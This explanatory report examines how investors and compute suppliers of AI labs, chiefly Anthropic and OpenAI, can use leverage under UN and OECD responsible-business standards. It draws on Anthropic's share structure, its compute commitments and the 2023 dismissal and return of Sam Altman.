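# Leverage, escalation and responsible exit for investors and suppliers of AI labs

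## Who backs AI labs and what responsible-business standards ask of them

AI labs are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable AI models. Building these models takes a lot of money and compute (chips, data centres and the cloud services that rent them out). The labs get much of both from their backers, which are other companies and funds.

Investors and suppliers may be able to influence what an AI lab does, even though they don't run it. Broadly, under general standards on business and human rights, a company with ties to someone else's harmful conduct should use its influence to stop the harm, press harder if that fails, and end the relationship responsibly as a last resort. Most of the practice behind these standards comes from mining, clothing manufacturing and banking. Their application to AI is recent and limited.

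### The kinds of backer

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, so its outside investors are Alphabet's shareholders. OpenAI was still private in early December 2026, with a stock-market listing only a possibility, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Anthropic listed in November 2026 and had to publish a prospectus, which makes its backers much easier to see than OpenAI's, so most of the figures below concern Anthropic.

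Venture capital funds buy stakes in young companies, expecting most to fail and the gains from a few to cover the losses. *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) describes two funds that did well this way. Worldwide venture investment in AI grew from about $6.4 billion in 2012 to $147 billion in 2024, according to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries. By the third quarter of 2025, AI accounted for 56% of all venture investment.

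Sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's money, tend to invest later and in larger sums; Singapore's GIC is one of Anthropic's investors. Ordinary savers have held stakes indirectly through listed funds. MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process* lists Anthropic as 7.5% of the assets of the Baillie Gifford US Growth trust in June 2026, and 2.6% of Scottish Mortgage's. Employees hold shares because labs pay them partly in stock. Since Anthropic's listing, anyone with a brokerage account has been able to buy its shares. Anthropic (2026) put the public offering at 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion.

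AI labs' backers also include suppliers of compute. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft own data centres and rent out the machines inside them. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures many of them. In a funding announcement of May 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed new agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and five from Google and Broadcom, plus access to SpaceX's Colossus data centres. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

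### Suppliers that invest

Many of these suppliers also invest in the labs. In the usual deal, the supplier buys shares in a lab, or lends it money that can later turn into shares, and the lab signs a long contract to buy the supplier's compute. Part of the investment then comes back to the supplier as sales, while the supplier keeps the shares and any rise in their price. The lab gets cash and a place in the queue for scarce chips.

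Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, gives the terms for Anthropic's two largest supplier-investors, mostly from the final prospectus:

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Money put into Anthropic | about $18 billion | about $33 billion |
| Share of Anthropic after the offering | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| Value of that share at $83 | about $161 billion | about $147 billion |
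| Least that Anthropic must spend with the supplier | $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 |

Anthropic owes the sums in the last row whether or not it uses the capacity. It has promised to spend about six dollars with Amazon for each dollar Amazon invested, and nearer four with Google for each dollar Google invested. It must also spend at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft, which brings the total for the three clouds to $276.2 billion. However, Sean (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic pays only as the clouds deliver the capacity.

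Seven suppliers also bought $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the public offering. Google and Nvidia bought $10 billion each (Technopolis News, *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO*, 2026). AMD paid $2.5 billion towards an earlier promise to buy up to $5 billion of stock as its chips reached delivery and deployment milestones (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). Broadcom bought about $1 billion of shares. It is also a lender, and will finance Anthropic's chip rent through notes worth up to $42 billion (Rijo, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, 2026).

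Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Anthropic's models through their cloud marketplaces, which keep a fee and brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. All three offer AI models of their own. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that these partners "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that the resulting conflicts of interest are hard to foresee or contain. The cloud companies have a financial reason not to restrain Anthropic, since persuading it to delay a model would delay their own fees and probably lower the value of their Anthropic shares. Those shares carry no vote, so the companies can influence the lab only through contracts and conversation.

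### The Guiding Principles and three forms of involvement

The main standard is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*. Its 31 principles cover the duty of states to protect people from abuse by companies, the responsibility of companies to respect human rights, and access to remedy for victims. John Ruggie, a political scientist appointed by the UN Secretary-General, drew them up, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in June 2011. The vote was unanimous, according to Shift, a non-profit that specialises in the principles.

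These standards are not binding law, and Ruggie's text expressly disclaims any new obligation under international law. They set an expectation that applies to every company, regardless of size, sector or ownership, and goes beyond obeying national law. It covers a venture fund with thirty staff as well as Amazon, though the fund's procedures can be simpler. Some legislatures have since written similar duties into law, as in the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive. Ordinary law also covers extreme cases. Most countries prohibit complicity in a crime, and the usual test in international criminal law is whether someone knowingly gave practical help that had a substantial effect on the crime.

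How much a company must do depends on how it is involved. The OECD illustrates each form of involvement with an invented AI company.

A company causes a harm when its own conduct produces it. In the OECD's scenario, a developer trains a generative model on its users' private data without properly informing them, and fails to stop the model leaking the data in its answers. The developer has caused the breach of privacy, so it has to stop the breach, prevent another, and remedy the harm to the people whose data leaked.

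A company contributes to a harm when its conduct combines with someone else's to produce it, or when it makes the harm easier or gives another party an incentive to do it. Trivial contributions do not count. The OECD gives the example of a developer whose software monitors workers through cameras, emails and chat, and flags those who speak badly of their employer. The developer sells it to a warehouse operator with a record of union busting, and the operator uses the results to dismiss people who are organising a union. The developer has contributed to the harm because the intended use was likely to do harm, the design lacked safeguards, and the customer's record was a warning. If a university instead gets the software for a study of productivity and secretly uses it to monitor its own staff, the developer has not substantially facilitated the harm, because neither the stated use nor the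 customer gave it reason to expect any.

A contributor must both stop its own contribution and use its leverage, meaning its ability to change the other party's harmful practice, to reduce whatever harm remains. It must also share in the remedy. An investor that contributes to harm must therefore do more than raise its concerns privately with management. If the developer writes stern letters to the warehouse operator while continuing to sell it the same product, it has used its leverage but has not stopped its own contribution.

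A company can also be directly linked, through a business relationship, to a harm it neither caused nor contributed to. The OECD's example is a developer of a skin cancer detection tool that buys training images from a labelling firm whose workers look at graphic pictures all day without psychological support. The developer must use whatever leverage it has over the firm and try to build more if it has too little. It does not have to provide the remedy itself. But the OECD warns that a developer that keeps buying and does nothing may in time become a contributor to the harm.

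None of these scenarios features a lab and its backer, so applying them to backers takes some judgement. Suppose a stranger uses a lab's model to break into a hospital's computers. The cloud company that hosts the model and a fund with 2% of the lab's shares are both directly linked to that harm, but normally no more than that. This changes if the cloud company knows that the lab has dropped a safety test and speeds up delivery of new capacity anyway. It also changes if a funder releases money only if the lab meets a launch date that leaves no time for testing, because that gives the lab an incentive to skip the tests. Rijo reported that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. A revenue target is an ordinary term and no evidence of harm, but a careful backer would ask what it encourages. Backers can also cause harm themselves, for example if a cloud company's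 data centre drains a town's water supply.

A backer that contributes to a lab's harm has to change what it is doing, but one that is only directly linked to the harm may keep supplying the lab while it tries to persuade the lab to change.

### Due diligence and severity

In the Guiding Principles, due diligence is a company's continuing work to find, prevent and account for harm to people. The company assesses the harm it may be involved in, acts on what it finds, tracks whether the action worked, and reports on it. Due diligence before an acquisition, by contrast, means checking the target for hidden costs to the buyer. An investor following the Guiding Principles therefore starts with the people a lab may harm, rather than with the money the investor could lose if they sue.

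Ruggie's commentary recommends starting the review early, while the parties are still settling contract terms, and repeating it before major decisions such as a product launch. For a backer of an AI lab, that would mean asking questions before a funding round or capacity deal and again before an important model release, since a review from two years ago covers models the lab has since replaced. The company should also consult the people it might harm. It can hardly do this directly for a model with hundreds of millions of users, so the commentary accepts consulting independent experts and civil-society groups instead.

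No company can address every harm at once, so it has to rank them by severity, meaning how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches, and how hard it is to undo. The OECD gives an AI example for each. A system that helps set prison sentences scores high on gravity. A biased system that cancels welfare payments for thousands of families scores high on reach. A chatbot that encourages a user to harm himself may cause damage that cannot be undone.

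A harm that has already happened can be ranked by severity alone. For one that has not, likelihood matters too, and the OECD treats the significance of a risk as a function of both but gives no formula. Suppose one harm from an AI lab is certain and injures 1,000 people a year, all of whom recover, while another has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of killing 10 million. The expected toll of the second is 1,000 deaths a year, so it clearly ranks first. If the chance were one in a million, the expected toll would be ten deaths a year and the order would be debatable. Published estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe differ by at least a factor of 100, so two honest backers could assess the same lab in the same way and reach opposite priorities.

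The possibility of irreparable harm gives some reason not to rank risks simply by multiplying severity by likelihood. Principle 24 puts first the harms that are most severe, or that a delay would make impossible to repair, and does not mention likelihood. On that reading, a backer should keep an unlikely catastrophe near the top of its list even while experts dispute the odds. The drawback is that a sufficiently terrible possibility can draw attention away from harm that is already happening to, say, data labellers. The OECD's practical advice is to monitor both kinds of harm, have a process ready for each, and respond to whichever is most significant at the time. This is sensible, but the company still has to make the difficult judgement of which is most significant.

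### The OECD guidance for AI and its critics

The OECD published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* on 19 February 2026. All OECD member countries, 17 partner governments and the EU support it, according to *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance* (Abelson and Bijelic, 2026). The guidance sorts companies into three groups, which are suppliers of AI inputs, companies that build and operate AI systems, and companies that use them. The first group includes many backers of AI labs, such as venture funds and other providers of capital, compute and cloud providers, and semiconductor manufacturers. A company can belong to several groups, as Google does. The guidance excludes mining and the manufacture of hardware components because the OECD covers them elsewhere.

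The guidance follows the OECD's general framework of six steps, which run in parallel and repeat:

1. Build responsible conduct into policies and management. A backer would put a senior person in charge and tell labs what it expects of them.
2. Identify and assess harm, actual and potential. Suppliers of inputs should ask high-risk AI developers which standards they have committed to, what serious risks they have found, how they rank them, and what they plan to do by when. If a developer will not answer, the supplier can turn to outside safety ratings or reports by non-governmental organisations, and keep asking.
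3. Stop, prevent and reduce the harm. The use of leverage belongs here, as does ending the relationship.
4. Track the results.
5. Communicate what the company has done.
6. Provide remedy, or cooperate in it, where the company caused or contributed to the harm.

Some of the advice to developers is familiar from AI safety. The OECD suggests training a smaller model if the developer doubts it can make the planned one safe, securing model weights (the files that contain the trained model), and halting development and deployment responsibly when serious harm is imminent. A backer could hold a lab to these measures.

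OECD Watch, a network that represents civil-society groups at the OECD, found that the text "falls short of expectations" but still recommends using it. It mainly objects that the guidance does not set out the range of harms AI can do and covers repressive governments as customers too briefly. TUAC's *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*, a statement from the trade unions' advisory body at the OECD, criticises the decision not to address particular risks in detail. The unions overstate their case when they claim that the text makes no reference to the risks AI poses to workers, because it includes the scenario about union organisers. They are right that it contains few concrete recommendations on any single risk.

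The harshest criticism comes from the Manushya Foundation, a rights group in Southeast Asia. Linis-Dinco (2026), in *Manushya's Statement on the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, objects to treating human rights violations as business risks to manage, and wants binding law. She is wrong that the guidance leaves out data labellers, since it mentions them several times. She also complains that its strongest wording for companies that deal with repressive states is "consider", which is a fair reading of the passage she has in mind.

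The vagueness is the more practical problem for backers, because an investor or cloud company that follows all six steps will still not know which practices at a lab are unacceptable, or how much testing is enough before a release. The OECD acknowledges that most of its examples concern the companies that build AI. It gives investors their own list of ten suggestions, from raising concerns in private to voting against directors and selling their stakes, but cloud and chip companies have to work from examples for suppliers in general.

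The guidance is voluntary, but there is a route for complaints. Governments that adhere to the OECD's wider guidelines for multinational companies run offices called National Contact Points, where any person or organisation can bring a case against a company. These offices offer mediation and must publish a final statement. They can also make recommendations, which the company is free to ignore.

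## What leverage is and which backers have it

Leverage lets a company reduce harm that someone else is doing. In the commentary to Principle 19 of the UN Guiding Principles, Ruggie defined it as "the ability to effect change in the wrongful practices of an entity" that causes harm. Under this fairly narrow definition, an investor who can get a meeting with a lab's chief executive at a day's notice, but can't get the lab to finish a safety test before a release, has access to the lab but no leverage over its testing. The same investor might have plenty of leverage over something else, such as how the lab treats its data labellers.

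Ruggie advises a company that has leverage to use it. He says a company with too little should try to get more, for example by offering the other party training or other incentives, or by joining up with others. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after assessing the harm that leaving could do.

Ruggie didn't specify how much money a company should be willing to lose in using its leverage. He defined leverage as an ability, so a cloud company that could make a lab change its ways has leverage and should use it, even if it would lose sales. The OECD is less strict, asking companies to use leverage "to the extent possible" and to respond in proportion to their size, their involvement and the severity of the harm. Under that standard, a cloud company could reasonably decline to risk a $110 billion contract over a minor harm, but the size of the contract wouldn't justify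 keeping quiet about a severe one.

### Leverage, ownership, control and responsibility

The owner of a small bakery usually takes the profits, decides what to bake, and has to answer for it if the bread makes people ill. At an AI lab, profits, control and responsibility can belong to different people.

Ownership is a claim on the lab's profits, and control is the power to make its decisions, such as choosing directors or approving a merger. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders but has no control over it, while some of the people who choose Anthropic's directors have no claim on its profits. Leverage is weaker than control because the lab can still refuse. It also doesn't depend on ownership, since a data centre company with no shares in a lab can have a lot of leverage if the lab's models run on its machines.

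Under Principle 19, a company's involvement in a harm determines whether it has to act, and its leverage affects what it should do. A newspaper publisher that does no business with a lab may be able to embarrass it into dropping a product, but has no responsibility under the Guiding Principles for what the lab does. A fund with 0.1% of the lab's shares has very little leverage but is still linked to the lab's harms. If responsibility depended on leverage, a company could avoid responsibility by giving up its influence, for example by taking non-voting shares.

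### Five kinds of leverage

Shift's guide to leverage, written for companies in general, sorts it into five kinds. Backers of AI labs could use all five.

Traditional commercial leverage comes from the ordinary parts of a deal, such as price, contract terms, audits and renewal. A cloud company could offer a lab earlier delivery of new machines if the lab lets outside experts test its models. An investor could make a share purchase conditional on the lab reporting serious incidents to its board.

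A company can also use broader business leverage, which it exercises alone but outside the usual terms of trade, often by offering help. A chip company could lend a lab its security engineers to protect the model weights, and a venture fund could pay for an independent safety audit of every AI company it has invested in. Such help suits backers who can't make credible threats.

Backers can gain leverage over a lab by acting jointly with other companies. If only one cloud company requires safety tests, a lab can take its next order to a competitor, but it can't easily do that if all the large cloud companies require the same tests. Competition law limits how far rivals can agree on such requirements, as the OECD cautions in its advice on building leverage with other companies.

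Shift's fourth kind of leverage is bilateral engagement, in which a company works separately with someone outside the industry, such as a government or a campaign group. An investor worried about a lab's models could ask the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, what it has found and whether the lab cooperates. A supplier could support a law that requires every lab to report incidents. The OECD likewise suggests that companies encourage regulators to inspect and enforce.

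The last kind is collaboration among many parties, usually to write a standard. The Partnership on AI, whose members include companies, universities and civil-society groups, has published practices for labelling AI-generated images and video. A backer can then ask a lab to meet a published standard, which is easier to defend than one the backer made up.

These methods range from obliging a lab to do something to persuading it that it should. Shift's advisers think persuasion may change behaviour more often, which is encouraging for backers of AI labs, since most of them cannot oblige a lab to do anything. But a lab needs a reason to listen to a backer who relies on persuasion, and for many backers that reason is the possibility, stated or not, that the lab could lose their money or machines.

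### What makes leverage strong

The strength of a threat to withdraw depends on how much the lab would lose, how fast it could find another source, and what the threat would cost the backer. A simple inequality puts these together. Let *L* be what the lab would lose each month without the backer, *T* the number of months it would need to find a replacement, and *p* the probability, in the lab's opinion, that the backer would carry out the threat. Let *C* be the cost to the lab of doing what the backer asks. The lab should give way if

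*p* × *L* × *T* > *C*

Suppose a cloud company asks a lab to delay a model by a month to finish a safety test, and the delay would cost the lab $500 million. The lab earns $2 billion a month from models on that company's machines and would need six months to move them elsewhere, so being cut off would cost it $12 billion. The lab should agree to the delay if it sees more than about a 4% chance that the company would cut it off for refusing. If the company instead asked the lab to give up a whole generation of models, at a cost of $50 billion, the lab would lose less by refusing even if it were sure to be cut off.

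So the same backer can have strong leverage over a cheap practice and none over an expensive one. The backer's own costs affect *p*, because a lab is unlikely to believe a threat that would ruin the backer. Persuasion works mostly by lowering *C*, for example by showing the lab that a test would take a week rather than a month.

The inequality doesn't account for a lab refusing an easy request to discourage further ones, or agreeing to a difficult one because it thinks the backer is right. It also includes only the threat of the backer leaving, though many backers could do something smaller, like withholding an optional service.

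### Who holds the votes at Anthropic

A US company that wants to sell shares to the public first has to file a registration statement, known as S-1. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, sets out five classes of common stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, and also the co-founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
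| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The co-founders can outvote everyone else on almost anything that goes to a general vote, including the election of the directors that the trust doesn't choose. Issuing more stock can't dilute their 50.1%. Each also owns about 240 million Class A shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The chief executive, Dario Amodei, also votes the shares of two charities under irrevocable proxies, which Rijo found among the exhibits to the filing.

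Anthropic warned buyers that holders of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" that goes to a vote. There are two exceptions. If no majority of the co-founders agrees on how to vote the Class F share, it follows the split among Class A holders, who then decide the result. The Class F share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three co-founders at the company. Even then, the trust would choose most of the board.

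The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. In October it had four members and one empty seat. Neil Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the US government. The trust can appoint and remove Anthropic's directors, who oversee management. It has no vote on other shareholder matters.

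In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who covers AI, concluded from a close reading of the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. None of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety, which supports his view. An investor who wants Anthropic to be more careful could still write to the trustees, since they can replace most of the directors and have no shares whose price they need to protect.

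Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which helps such an investor a little. Its directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. If a shareholder asks for a safety measure that lowers profit, the directors can't dismiss the request by citing a duty to maximise profit. They can still reject it for other reasons, and most shareholders can't respond by voting.

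### Cash and compute commitments

A company that badly needs money has to listen to the people who can provide it, whether or not they have votes. Anthropic doesn't badly need money now. By Mowshowitz's account, it has raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of that at the time of the October filing. Share sales in November brought in up to $119.5 billion more, although the company had planned for existing holders to sell some of those shares and keep the proceeds.

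On the other side, Anthropic has promised to buy compute. Its October filing left the total blank. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases in the filing, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases. Anthropic later put the total at about $895.4 billion, then at $900.9 billion on 10 November. This covers purchases and leases that run as far as 2045. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

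If the $451.6 billion includes the first year's bill, the payments average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. The $131 billion would cover the bills for roughly a year and a half if Anthropic had no revenue and no other costs. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion a year at that pace, and many of its customers can cut their spending at short notice, so it needs a lot of growth to pay for the compute. If growth continues, shareholders will have little financial leverage for years. If it stalls, Anthropic will have to raise money or renegotiate, and the investors and lenders it turns to could ask for a lot in return.

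Only investors who supply new money would gain leverage this way. Someone who buys existing shares on the stock market pays the seller, not Anthropic.

### Whether suppliers have more leverage than shareholders

When a holder of Class A shares sells, someone else buys them and Anthropic carries on as before. A very large sale could lower the share price, which matters to Anthropic because it pays its staff partly in stock, but the effect is indirect and also hurts the seller. *L* in the inequality is therefore close to zero. An early investor in a young company has much more leverage, because the company may have no other source of money and is still deciding how to work, but Anthropic is well past that stage.

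Losing a supplier would hurt far more, although Anthropic can get some replacement compute quickly. In the third quarter of 2026 it used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which it said cost "significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that this short-term compute was one of the two main reasons an operating profit in the second quarter turned into a loss. Very large amounts take years to arrange. Anthropic has ordered Google's TPU chips for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion.

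So *L* and *T* are both large for the biggest suppliers. The remaining factor, whether Anthropic would believe a threat, varies a lot from one supplier to another.

| Backer | What Anthropic would lose | Time to replace it | Cost to the backer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Class A holder who sells | Almost nothing | None | Small |
| Amazon or Google | Computing capacity, further funding, sales through the cloud marketplace | Probably years for the full amount | Over $100 billion of orders, and some of the value of its Anthropic shares |
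| SpaceXAI | Capacity worth up to $3.1 billion a month | Months, at higher prices | The same monthly rent, until it finds another use for the machines |

Amazon could do great damage to Anthropic by switching off its servers, but it would risk Anthropic's orders and the value of its own stake. It might also breach its contract. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, explains that Anthropic can end its agreements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to remedy the breach. A cloud company that cut Anthropic off without a contractual ground would probably give Anthropic the right to end the agreement and claim damages.

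SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, can leave much more easily. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on its Nvidia-based capacity over terms that extend into 2029, but either company can cancel on 90 days' written notice once the no-cancellation periods end in January and March 2027. At the full rate of $3.1 billion a month, the capacity would cost $37 billion a year. Anthropic's minimum commitments to Amazon and Google average about $11 billion and $17 billion a year over their terms, though it may well buy more. SpaceXAI also trains its own models, so it could use the freed machines itself, or it could rent them to someone else while compute is scarce.

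On paper, then, SpaceXAI has the strongest leverage of any single backer of Anthropic. But its right to cancel isn't specifically tied to safety, and because SpaceXAI competes with Anthropic, it has commercial reasons to cancel. If SpaceXAI asked Anthropic to delay a model for more testing, Anthropic would have reason to suspect that SpaceXAI wanted to catch up. Google has the same problem, since its own lab competes with Anthropic.

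Amazon, Google and Microsoft can more credibly threaten smaller steps than a cut-off. If its distribution contract allows, a cloud company could decline to offer a model on its marketplace until it has seen the safety test results. It would lose only its fee on that model. It could also attach conditions to capacity or money it hasn't yet promised.

Shift advises companies to look for moments when they are especially able to use their leverage, and Anthropic's agreements create several. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, if Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Anthropic can ask Google for more money until December 2030, subject to conditions on revenue and compute contracts. SpaceXAI's first opportunities come in early 2027. The conditions on the Amazon and Google money reward growth. Adding a safety condition would have only a modest effect,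 because the amounts are small compared with Anthropic's cash. Amazon's best opportunity was probably just before it signed its latest agreement in April 2026, when Anthropic had the most to gain from the deal.

Suppliers also depend on the labs. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts signed contracts for AI compute at face value, including optional amounts. It attributes $730.4 billion to OpenAI, $671.5 billion to Anthropic and $70.9 billion to Microsoft, the next largest buyer. Oracle holds about $300 billion of these contracts, all with OpenAI. Oracle would put that entire sum at risk by dropping OpenAI, so OpenAI has little reason to believe a threat to do so. The tally rests partly on announced figures, and most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms, so it could be easier for one side to leave than it appears.

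Overall, suppliers have more leverage over Anthropic than its shareholders do. Shareholders can argue their case and wait until the company needs money. The large suppliers can already harm Anthropic enough for it to notice, but carrying out the threats that would hurt it most would, in most cases, also hurt the suppliers most. SpaceXAI is the exception. Anthropic also spreads its orders over several suppliers that each want the next order, which weakens any supplier that makes demands alone.

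### Chip makers and clouds as control points

The OECD uses the term "control points" for companies through which much of an industry has to pass, and defines them as "key points of visibility, leverage or transformation" in the development or trade of a product. Smelters are a familiar example, because a small number of them process ore from many mines. Once a smelter has mixed the ore, nobody can tell which mine it came from, so a phone maker checks the smelter instead of visiting every mine.

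Control points are generally relatively few, do business with many other companies, and face regulation and audits now or will soon. The OECD's examples in AI are semiconductor manufacturers, foundation models (large models that other companies build on) and very large online platforms. It doesn't name cloud companies.

Chip makers clearly have the first feature. Almost every lab depends on a handful of chip designers, and many of those depend on TSMC. But once a chip maker such as Nvidia has sold a chip to a data centre, it may have little idea which model the buyer is training or whether anyone has tested it. It also has less to withhold after the sale, although the OECD points out that a seller can still restrict services the product needs, such as updates and customer support. Governments regulate advanced chips, but mainly to control which countries can buy them.

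Cloud companies fit the definition better in most respects, even though they aren't among the examples. A few of them serve most of the labs, and they rent out machines continuously, so they can see roughly how much compute a customer uses and can stop providing it. Confidentiality terms and encryption limit what else they can see. Cloud companies fit less well on regulation, because their audits mostly cover security and privacy and reveal little about how safe a customer's models are.

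The OECD's advice on control points is mainly meant to save effort. A company that deals with a control point should check that it carries out its own due diligence, and can then have some confidence in the companies behind it without investigating each one. For this to work with cloud companies, they would have to examine the labs they serve. An investor who assumed that Amazon was checking Anthropic would be relying on a company with a financial interest in finding nothing wrong.

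Shareholders can also put pressure on labs through the companies that supply them. A pension fund whose Anthropic shares can't change a vote may also own shares in Amazon, Microsoft or Nvidia, where each share carries one vote and no founder holds a majority. It could ask those companies what safety information they require from the labs they supply, and vote against directors who have no answer. This wouldn't work as well at Alphabet, because the founders hold most of the votes.

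## How investors have used leverage over AI labs so far

The best-documented uses of leverage over AI labs concern OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's backers mainly used their leverage to protect and increase the value of their investments. Anthropic's investors disagreed with one another after the company's limits on the use of its models put its sales at risk.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit company with capped returns for investors, and kept the non-profit's board in charge. The board's duty was to the non-profit's mission, so it could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors.

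OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday 17 November 2023. The board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it and gave no fuller public explanation, so this isn't a clear case of directors choosing safety over profit.

Microsoft was by far OpenAI's largest investor, but it had no board seat and learned of Altman's dismissal only 10 to 15 minutes before he did. GeekWire reviewed documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, including a 2019 memo showing that Microsoft could veto some major decisions, such as a merger or a change of corporate structure. But it could not veto Altman's dismissal. The venture funds had even less power. Most had bought in through a $300 million share purchase in April 2023, which gave them a share of the profits but no control (Fortune, 2023).

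Some of the funds tried withholding money. Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of shares from OpenAI's employees, at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. It hadn't yet paid, and told OpenAI that Altman's departure would affect its actions, according to NDTV. The money would have gone to the employees, so losing it wouldn't have hurt OpenAI's budget, but the prospect of losing it gave them a financial reason to want Altman back. Other investors considered suing the directors. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investors, Led by Thrive, Angle to Bring Back Altman*, Vinod Khosla, whose firm was one of the earliest investors, predicted "a multi-month legal battle" if the director Adam D'Angelo held out.

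None of this worked over the weekend. The directors offered Altman's job to several executives, then gave it to Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch.

Microsoft prepared to hire the employees who made OpenAI valuable. By Saturday evening it had the papers ready for a new subsidiary that could employ them. On Sunday night its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Microsoft would hire Altman and key members of his team. Microsoft estimated that absorbing the OpenAI team would cost about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the shares they would give up. By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reversed Altman's firing, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced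 that Altman would return under a new board.

The staff's threat to leave probably decided the matter, and a later article in Fortune (2023) reached the same conclusion. Investors had been pressing the board since the weekend, and the new pressure on Monday came from the 97% of staff who said they would leave. Microsoft's offer made the threat credible because the staff could move there together without losing much money. Without the staff's loyalty to Altman, Microsoft would have had little to threaten the board with, so a backer can't expect this to work whenever it dislikes a board's decision.

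Altman then consulted Microsoft about the new directors. Nadella and his colleagues objected to Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business, and Nadella also objected to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. In 2026 he acknowledged at trial that he had opposed both because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, GeekWire reported. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought the economist Larry Summers "too risky", but Summers joined the board anyway.

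Nadella testified that Altman had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Law360's *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* reports that he also denied demanding Altman's return. The motives he gave were commercial. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that he feared staff would leave en masse and wanted to keep Altman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people Nadella had suggested for the board had a background in safety, he answered that he hadn't thought safety was the problem.

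### Funding that depended on a new structure

Microsoft had tied its investment to commercial results before the crisis. Mira Murati, then a senior executive at OpenAI, testified that in 2022 Altman told her a revenue target of $100 million mattered for Microsoft's continued investment. The next round was worth as much as $10 billion, and OpenAI expanded its sales operation to reach the target.

In October 2024, investors made their funding of OpenAI conditional on a change in its corporate structure. Thrive led a $6.6 billion round that valued OpenAI at $157 billion, and Microsoft, Nvidia and SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, joined it. Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024) reports that the investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't finish changing to a for-profit structure within two years. ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding,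 but it drove a hard bargain* attributes this right to only some of the investors, and adds that OpenAI restricted their funding of its rivals. OpenAI could make demands of its own because many investors wanted to join the round.

SoftBank made up to $20 billion of a planned investment in OpenAI depend on OpenAI's restructuring. SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) set out a commitment of up to $40 billion, including $10 billion that SoftBank planned to pass on to other investors. SoftBank would pay the first $10 billion in April 2025. The second payment, due in December, would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI had completed its restructuring by the end of the year, or in some circumstances early in 2026, and $10 billion if it hadn't.

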